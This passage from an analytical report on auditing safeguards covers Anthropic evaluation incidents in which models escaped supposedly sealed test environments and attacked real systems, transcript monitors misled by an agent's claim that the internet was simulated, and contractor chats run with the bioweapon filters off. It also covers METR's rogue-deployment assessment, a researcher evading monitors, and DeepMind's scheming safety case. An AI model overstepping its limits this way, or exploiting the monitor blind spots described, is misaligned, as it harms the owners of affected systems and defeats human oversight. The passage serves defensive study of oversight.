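The open internet connection was a latent condition that usually did no harm. In three of the four incidents, it mattered only after the model had trouble reaching its intended target. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its target, and the research model could not reach its target at all. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally given its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. All three models then searched more widely and found the internet.

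The Opus 4.6 run exposed a second latent condition, a fault in Anthropic's software that disabled the command for ending a task. The model used the command when it found that it could not finish, then tried to end the task seven more times. It began exploring beyond its environment only after the first attempt failed, so an alert on failed stop commands could have brought a person to the run before the break-in. An oversight procedure that lets people stop an agent should also let the agent stop itself, and should raise an alarm if that fails.

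Several other safeguards could have stopped the models or revealed what they were doing, but nearly all depended on the assumption that the environment was sealed. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers that block hacking to measure what the models could do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only in a properly contained environment. Its instructions did not limit where a model could look for the hidden text. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran only automatic reviews afterwards, on a sample of transcripts. In its August account of its security work, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

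This makes the open connection an unusual common-cause failure. Anthropic had left the other safeguards off or kept them weak because it believed that the first one worked; the open connection didn't break them. A diagram of the company's defences would have shown classifiers, monitors and transcript reviews, but multiplying their miss rates would have given a badly wrong result for these tests.

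Each company may also have relied on the other to check the connection. Anthropic says both could have checked internet access before the tests and read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a model that discovers the description is false hasn't been told to stay offline.

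Reviewing only a sample was a poor way to find such rare events. If seven runs contain a break-in, a company that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts with a filter that never misses one has a 30% chance of finding at least one of the seven. Reviewing 25% raises the chance to 87%. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since a sampled review could have found one by luck, but the company started looking only after a competitor's disclosure.

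### When the transcript misleads the filter

A company can also use stored transcripts to test whether its current monitors would have caught an old failure. Anthropic ran several monitors on transcripts from the first three incidents. Its commercial hacking classifiers would have blocked all three. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

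Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

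For the research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. When the monitor saw only the actions, it did not flag the incident. Relying on either version of the transcript alone is therefore unsafe. An organisation could run its filter once with the reasoning and once without, and pass on anything flagged either time, but this would produce more false alarms.

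An organisation could also show the filter one piece of a transcript at a time. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified a result as real only about 1% of the time. METR's investigators had a related problem at OpenAI, where the model they used to read transcripts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A filter that reads 30 hours of an agent's justifications may judge the agent's final action less accurately than one that sees only that action.

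The wide search found the Mythos 5 incident again, so the same problem did not prevent detection in that case. But Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude, and a filter so closely related to the agent is likely to share some of its blind spots.

Finding an incident is much quicker than explaining it. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It had also re-run the research model from the point at which it stopped, and the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been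 luck. The July findings on which systems the models had entered held up much better than the explanation of why they had entered them.

### Contractors without a biological-weapons filter

AI companies pay many contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, which are then used for training. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 it did not run them on any traffic from its contractor platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the details, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

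The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no warning reached a reviewer. This was a latent condition that lasted eleven months, and a common-cause failure because one setting disabled two safeguards. If it had switched off only the blocking, reviewers would still have received the flags and might have asked why the conversations had not been blocked.

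A simple count could have exposed the gap. The platforms handled around 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifiers recorded no verdicts on any of them. A company that compares the number of exchanges on each route with the number of verdicts will notice a route with no verdicts, even if it doesn't know which setting is at fault.

### Fifty thousand people whom someone else had vetted

Outside vendors chose the contractors, and with the classifiers off, Anthropic depended more heavily on those choices. Anthropic says that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable of the two kinds of attacker it plans for, individuals or small groups with limited resources. It also acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave.

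Even if only one person in 100,000 would seek help with a biological weapon, the workforce formula gives a 39% chance of at least one among 50,000. This assumes that contractors resemble everyone else. If word had spread that these accounts had no filter, the people most interested in misusing them would have had a reason to apply.

Better vetting would help, but vetting 50,000 people thoroughly is expensive, and a clean record is weak evidence about someone's intentions. Restricting access is probably more effective. The vast majority of the contractors were able to hold open-ended conversations, not only rate a fixed set of answers. Presumably few of them needed a model without biological safeguards, so Anthropic could have left the classifiers on by default and exempted only named red-teamers.

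A separate incident on the same platforms showed that some contractors would break the rules. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives direct access to models. They had used it for work that nobody had assigned. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says that nobody took the models themselves or any customer data. As with the hacking tests, the prompt to look came from outside the company.

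### What the search of contractor conversations covered

The raw conversations still existed, so Anthropic could search them after the fact. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
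| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful contained potentially dual-use content, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

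The result is more reassuring about the 62, since people read every one, than about the red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing in a random 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 concerning conversations among the 378. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved the closest reading, because Anthropic itself named red-teaming as a job through which an attacker could have got in. A harmful question from a malicious red-teamer would look much like one from an honest red-teamer, so investigators could not clear a transcript just because it was labelled "red-teaming". They would have to check whether the person had an assignment that called for the question, and whether the person kept going after the test had served its purpose.

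At five minutes each, people could have read all 1,197 transcripts in about 100 hours. Sonnet 5 flagged only about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, so Anthropic could have set the filter to flag ten times as many and still had people read every one in about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person. For a company worried about biological weapons, a lower miss rate seems well worth that much work. But no realistic number of staff could have read the 9.2 million transcripts from the hacking search.

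Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's view that the shortness of the conversations is reassuring. Someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or two steps, and a brief answer could get them past those. The objection is sound in principle, but how much it matters here depends on what the flagged conversations contained, which outsiders cannot check.

### The corrected rating from February

The gap also undermined a published risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reported a "very low but not negligible" risk that the company's models would help individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards it listed for the stronger models included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. When Anthropic published the report, the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months. The contractors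 were in effect exempt users, and outside vendors had vetted them.

In August, Anthropic changed the February rating to "low" and admitted that the earlier assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. It was right to change the rating even though the search had found no clear misuse, because a risk rating should reflect what could have happened as well as what did.

The August report also raised the rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. That change concerned current models, whereas the change to the chemical and biological rating corrected a judgement that was already wrong when Anthropic published it.

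Anthropic concluded that the contractor gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it has not found, which matters more than either rating. Mowshowitz agrees, and stresses how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. His commentary quotes two other examples from the August report. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Anthropic also believed more than once that it had stopped exposing models' private reasoning to the scoring process in training, then found further leaks. As with the contractor setting, each case involved a safeguard that was supposed to be in place but failed without any sign.

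### What a clean search can establish

An anonymous essay, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), finds that many of the August report's arguments about misaligned models treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Anthropic justifies this by saying that its models probably can't misbehave without leaving traces that its monitoring would detect. The reasoning is legitimate if that premise is true. Similarly, a search of past records that finds no misbehaviour is good evidence that none occurred only if the search would probably have detected it.

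Let s be the share of harmful cases whose records the organisation kept and searched, m₁ the filter's miss rate and m₂ the miss rate of the people who read what it flags. The chance that the search finds any particular harmful case is

D = s × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

If the records contain 80% of the harmful cases, the filter flags 70% of those and readers recognise 90% of what they see, D is about 50%. If there were H harmful cases and the search would find or miss each one independently, the chance of finding none is (1 − D)^H. At 95% confidence, a search that finds nothing is compatible with the following numbers:

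| Chance of finding any one case (D) | Harmful cases there could still be |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Four missed cases might be acceptable if they were minor errors, but one missed serious attempt to make a biological weapon would be too many, and even an excellent search could not rule that out. The table also assumes that misses are independent. If the filter cannot recognise a kind of failure at all, D is zero for that kind, and a search that finds nothing puts no limit on how many such failures occurred.

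The organisation therefore needs to estimate the filter's miss rate, which it can't do from the flagged transcripts alone. Staff could read a random sample of the transcripts that the filter passed, but this works badly when harm is rare. If they read 3,000 contractor exchanges and found nothing harmful, the true share of harmful ones could still be 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges.

Known cases are more useful for estimating how many incidents a search misses. The wide search of the hacking tests found all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic had more known cases on the contractor platforms. If its records show which red-teamers elicited harmful biological content, it could calculate what share of their transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. That would probably be the best available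 estimate of the miss rate, though real attackers might phrase their requests more discreetly.

A company can also estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search caught 10 of the 20 failures found by the first, so it seems to find about half of all failures, which puts the true total at about 30. Together the searches found 25, so both missed roughly five. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same cases, as two searches by related language models probably would.

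The results also depend on what a search counts as a failure. Anthropic's wide search found nothing else of similar or worse severity, but this does not rule out lesser incidents. According to the press report cited earlier, the company discovered Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police more than two months after 18 July, when it had already published the results of the wide search. Either the search did not cover that transcript, or it did not count the tip as serious enough to report.

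### Records that nobody kept or checked

A search of past records can find only what the organisation has kept. The EU's AI Act will require the logs of most high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, so if it had deleted transcripts after six months, the evidence would have been gone by the end of July. The same policy would have erased roughly the first half of the contractor conversations before anyone knew there was a reason to read them.

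Organisations may check few of the records they store. By mid-July 2026, Anthropic was running automatic monitors over its staff's use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, treats the sampling rates as the main finding about these monitors. One monitor read all the reasoning from the most common agent software but only 5% of another category, and a second read 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. Mowshowitz quotes rates of 0.2% and 0.02% for other traffic. If an agent's misbehaviour left traces in ten transcripts, a monitor that samples 25% of transcripts would have a 94% chance of reading at least one of them, while a monitor that samples 0.2% would have a 2% chance.

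Before people saw the results, a second filter removed false alarms. Mowshowitz reports that it reduced their number by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the true alerts for two kinds of case. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. Some filtering is unavoidable at that scale. Random losses would do limited harm, but the filter could discard every true alert about an agent that behaves badly in one consistent way. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

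For the hacking tests, network logs could have made the search much easier. Casar asked whether anyone had collected them and who was responsible for reviewing them. A network log lists the connections a machine makes, regardless of what the agent writes about them. False alarms would be rare, because a test environment that should have no internet access should make no outside connections, and a single one would prove that something was wrong. A fixed rule could have raised that alarm in January, without a language model to interpret the agent's reasoning.

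Companies have mixed incentives to search their records. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report serious AI incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. A company that never searches therefore has nothing to report. Anthropic's searches brought it critical headlines and letters from Congress. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage for companies that search by requiring every large developer to search its records at set intervals and publish what the search covered, how the filter performed on known cases and how many transcripts people read.

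## Deliberate tests of safeguards

An organisation can measure a check's miss rate without waiting for real failures. It can plant errors among the real items, run drills without warning staff, or raise a test alert and time how long people take to shut the system down. Because the testers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the miss rate, which approval logs do not include.

### Building and scoring a seeded test

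*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a test in which researchers planted mammograms whose outcomes were known in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. They chose 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. They gave each case a fictitious name and record number, then added the cases to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each case went to one radiologist. Cancer appears in about 0.3% of screening mammograms, and adding the cases slowly kept the share during the test to about 1%. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers revealed that it was a test.

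The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In a later laboratory session, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which were cancers, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the cancers that were missed in the clinic. This supports the earlier suspicion that experiments with many planted errors make checkers look better than they are, although other differences between clinic and laboratory may explain part of the gap.

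With only 50 planted cancers, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The 30% miss rate in the test also depends on which cases the researchers chose. Some were cancers that radiologists had already overlooked in real screening, so the 30% is not an estimate for all cancers.

The hypothetical bank could test its code reviewers in much the same way:

1. It writes harmful changes of several kinds, such as one that copies customer records to a test server, and makes them look like the agents' usual work.
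2. It adds harmless changes that look similar. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
3. It inserts a few each week and keeps the list from the reviewers and their managers.
4. It makes sure that a planted change cannot take effect if someone approves it.
5. It counts a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted problem, since a rejection for untidy formatting is just luck.

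The bank also has to decide where to insert the changes. Putting them straight into the review queue tests only the reviewers, while inserting them where the agents submit their own proposals also tests the classifier, the monitor and the rules that determine what reaches a person.

A few tests can be enough to find a safeguard that has failed completely. One planted request on each of Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have exposed the missing biological-weapons filter in 2025.

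### How many tests are enough

Showing that a check rarely fails takes many more tests. The 3/n limit used earlier comes from the chance that a check with miss rate p catches all of n independent seeded errors, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. If the bank planted ten harmful changes a week and reviewers caught every one, it could conclude the following:

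| Seeded errors, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 7 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 58 years |

A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 475 trials to show a rate below 1%. Even a team with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% standard, would get through 300 trials without a miss only 22% of the time.

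The bank could not solve this by planting more errors each week. Ten a week among 1,000 real changes would raise the share of harmful changes from 1% to about 2%. A hundred a week would raise it to 10%, and the reviewers would probably become more alert, as the radiologists seem to have done in the laboratory. The test would then measure closer attention than the reviewers normally give.

Even 30,000 trials without a failure would be evidence only about the kinds of error the bank had planted and the conditions at the time. The safeguards could still fail if a new kind of error appeared, someone later switched off a filter, or an agent learned what reviewers overlook.

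The bank needs trials that pass through both layers, because the layers may share a fault. If each layer catches all of 300 seeded errors in separate tests, the upper limit on each layer's miss rate is 1%. If the layers are independent, multiplying these limits gives an escape rate of at most 0.01%. That figure is more cautious than necessary because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains, combining such limits compounds their pessimism. But if the layers share a fault, the escape rate could be as high as 1%.

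### False threats on airport screens

Airport security is the best-established example of seeded testing. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot the false threat learn at once that it was a test, and the airport records the share of false threats that screeners detect. The US Transportation Security Administration requires extra training for officers whose monthly score falls below a target.

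The false threats are also meant to keep screeners attentive, because people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a threat.

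Planting targets seems to help people detect targets, but mainly ones like those planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary ones without increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. The more often a letter was planted, the more its detection improved, and there was little sign of benefit for a letter that was never planted. Letters are much simpler than weapons, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a varied set of weapons would help screeners find weapons in general.

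If the same holds for code review, seeded tests will gradually become less representative. A bank that plants only data leaks may train its reviewers to find data leaks, and their rising score will be little evidence that they catch other harmful changes. Experts can overlook even striking things they are not looking for. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules and only four reported a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. The bank could keep some kinds of error out of its regular tests and plant them only occasionally, to see whether reviewers have become better at finding those too.

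False threats can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray than to a bag.

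Screeners at that airport detected 88% of false threats, missing 12%. If they caught every unrealistic one, they would have missed about 18% of the realistic ones. Before using its own seeded errors, the bank could ask a few engineers outside the review team to pick them out from a mixed set. If the engineers do better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

A testing programme can fail unnoticed. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no threat image results in 2013. At some of them, the tests had been off for an extended period because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the testing software. The Transportation Security Administration had no process for checking whether every airport had submitted its results.

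### Covert tests and advance warning

Threat image projection tests only what a screener notices on a screen. In a covert test, undercover staff try to carry simulated weapons or explosives through a checkpoint, which also tests the scanners, the searches and the procedures. The results can be far worse than those from threat image projection. Fortune (2017) reported that investigators from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had often got mock weapons through American checkpoints. An unnamed source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80%.

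The official results are classified, so outsiders cannot check that figure. It also isn't directly comparable with the 12% of false threats that screeners missed at the European airport, because the countries, items and hiding places differed. Covert testers may also look for weak points, whereas the software inserts its images without targeting them. The covert test is more relevant to an organisation worried about a capable adversary, but its failure rate would exaggerate how often screeners miss a knife that a passenger forgot to unpack.

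Covert tests work only if staff do not know about them. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat tests that its local staff had been running at 40 airports, and officers did worse when the contractor ran them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared detection rates from thousands of later tests and found that, at passenger checkpoints, local testers consistently recorded higher rates than testers from headquarters.

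Officers passed every local test that the auditors watched but failed many of the tests run by headquarters. The auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

Another TSA office had better methods. It chose airports at random and told the local security director just before testing began. Its testers went to several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because they had no reliable way to stop word from spreading. The bank's reviewers could warn one another even faster, in a group chat, so the bank should plant errors with several teams at once and stop using each error once someone identifies it.

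TSA reported the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. It later concluded that neither the local results nor those from headquarters were reliable enough for national analysis, and designed a new testing programme. Local managers had an interest in good scores, so an organisation should have someone outside the tested team run the tests.

Finding a weakness does not ensure that anyone fixes it. From 2015, TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for resolving them, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from covert airport tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after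 the final report, TSA had not sent the required response.

### Timing the path from alert to shutdown

A drill can test whether people act on a warning in time. The bank could send its on-call staff a realistic alert about an agent that is running harmlessly in a sandbox. It would then record when the alert goes out, when someone opens it, when someone with authority decides to stop the agent, and when the agent takes its last action. The time of the last action matters because a stop command can fail, as the command for ending a task did in one of Anthropic's hacking tests.

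The average time to stop the agent can be misleading. If staff stop it within 12 minutes in 18 drills and never answer the alert in two others, the average covers only the 18 completed drills and leaves out the one alert in ten that went unanswered. The bank should report the share of all drills in which staff stopped the agent within its time limit, counting unanswered alerts as failures.

The 3/n rule also applies to drills. If staff met a 30-minute limit in all of 60 drills, they could still miss it in up to 5% of real alerts of the same kind. Getting even that much assurance would take five years of monthly drills. Some drills should take place at night and at weekends, when fewer people are available.

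An announced drill can show that the stop button works and that staff know the steps, but only an unannounced drill can show whether anyone is watching. Someone must be able to call off an unannounced drill and reach everyone who received the alert. Otherwise, staff may mistake it for a real emergency and shut down real services or call the police.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

Outsiders can also test how well AI companies oversee the agents they use internally. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concerns the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

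Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with published evidence and its own tests of the models. It considered what harmful actions agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

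A METR researcher took part in a three-week test inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The researcher, who had access to internal systems, played the part of a misbehaving AI model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read an AI model's written reasoning. METR therefore considered this kind of evasion very hard for the models of the time.

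This conclusion depends on agents revealing their plans in their reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, but a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation. Monitoring may also not cover all of an agent's activity. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in a later METR exercise, only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring. If harmful actions were equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of those it read would catch about 68% to 85% overall.

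The test involved one researcher at one company, Anthropic. It showed that the monitors had weaknesses, but it could not establish their miss rate or how the other three companies' monitors would have performed.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges several other limits on its independence:

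- Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR pointed this out only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, which affected the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions.
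- It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The companies' right to withdraw could have biased the results, because a company with embarrassing weaknesses had the most reason to leave. The other limits also tend to favour the companies, so METR's finding that their monitors could be fooled deserves more weight than the absence of sharper criticism. METR also avoided comparing the companies, so readers cannot tell which had weaker monitoring.

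METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its reassurance about large ones may already be out of date. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. The terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

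## Safety cases and the argument over relying on human oversight

A safety case is a written argument that connects the available evidence to a decision about whether to deploy an AI system. It starts from the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear energy maintain safety cases for as long as a system is in use, and some AI developers have begun to write them.

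A safety case can use human oversight as a premise. If the hypothetical bank argues that its agents cannot leak customer records because an engineer reads every change, the argument is only as strong as the evidence that engineers notice leaks. A false premise about a safeguard can also remain for months, as one did in the risk rating that Anthropic later corrected.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

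In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims. It did not try to prove that the model had none, which would be much harder.

Six outside reviewers examined this argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its main steps, which amount to the following:

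1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for.
2. AI agents inside the company will be under oversight that is at least as strong.
3. A misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. It would also need basic situational awareness, such as knowing where it is running and what limits it.
4. In tests, the model fell short on both abilities, and lacking either one would be enough to make it safe.

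The first two steps set the pass mark for the stealth tests, so the same test result can support opposite conclusions depending on how good the overseers are. Suppose a top human would score 90 on such a test and the model scores 40. The model is safe if getting past the company's oversight takes a score of 90, but not if a tired reviewer with a long queue would miss anything done by a model scoring above 30.

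The tests gave limited support. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests very informative: one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to evade a classifier. In another test, models tried to steer people's decisions without being noticed and succeeded 35% to 56% of the time. That result also counts against the second step, because the people in the experiment were a form of oversight and often failed.

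Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged all eleven to be worth about three distinct tests. They also pointed out that a company can supply the missing awareness, for example by putting internal documents into the model's instructions. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

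### The outside review and DeepMind's side

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, and the whole review took roughly four person-months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's writers, helped to create. Reviewers list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step, and the case is complete only when someone has answered each defeater or justified accepting the risk that remains. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the natural bias of people who write safety cases, so the review is best read as a one-sided argument against the system's safety.

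Barrett and colleagues' review includes a "counter-case" against relying on human oversight, in which they argue that DeepMind asserted its human baseline without demonstrating it. In its diagram, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the first step, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. DeepMind also did not say who would review the model's work, how fast they could intervene or who could switch it off. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees.

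Another argument against relying on human oversight is that AI agents differ from employees. They work faster, produce more than people can read, and can all fail in the same way because they are copies of one model. If agents help write the company's monitors and logging software, the overseers depend on the system they oversee.

The comparison with employees is also weak because few employees ever try to do serious harm. Suppose one in 10,000 of Google's staff tried each year, or about 185 people in a decade. If all of them failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.6%, by the 3/n rule. If only one in a million tried each year, there would be about two attempts in a decade, and even a 78% chance of success per attempt would be compatible with both failing. A misaligned model running as thousands of copies could make 1,000 attempts in a short time, and at a 1.6%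 chance each, about 16 would succeed.

DeepMind had already conceded much of this. Its list of weak points included the speed of AI agents, their greater number of opportunities, the volume of AI-written code awaiting review and the economic pressure to oversee it less closely. It also admitted that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It still judged that the argument would hold for the near future, and limited it to the model's immediate successors over four months. In the paper's summary, DeepMind called the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is more cautious than the "could not" in the diagram. DeepMind also released its tests for others to use, and the reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying advanced models.

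A fair verdict on the safety case depends partly on its purpose. If it was exploratory research, one would hope it listed unsolved problems. If DeepMind used it to justify deployment, the company relied on a premise it had given several reasons to doubt. The reviewers could not establish the purpose, and they judged the safety case by the stricter standard for justifying deployment.

Barrett and colleagues had no records of how DeepMind's oversight worked in practice, so they did not show that it was poor. Hardly any AI system could meet their standard at present. They note that safety engineers typically want the chance of a severe failure to be around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing that through tests alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. They therefore want evidence about how the model behaves and how the company is run, including the company's control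 of software changes, its safety culture and whether anyone has the authority to veto a deployment.

### Three large losses under ordinary oversight

Barrett and colleagues use three corporate disasters to challenge the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly. In 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders to the market and lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that no second technician had checked the installation, and that staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before trading opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

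On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An automatic check had passed the file, and the company released it without first trying it on a small group of customers.

The French bank Société Générale announced in January 2008 that it had lost €4.9 billion closing positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up and hidden behind fictitious trades. Controllers had received dozens of alerts about his trading but repeatedly accepted his explanations.

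| Case | Loss | Deliberate deception? | Above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million | No | No |
| CrowdStrike | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | No | Yes |
| Société Générale | €4.9 billion, then about $7 billion | Yes | Yes |

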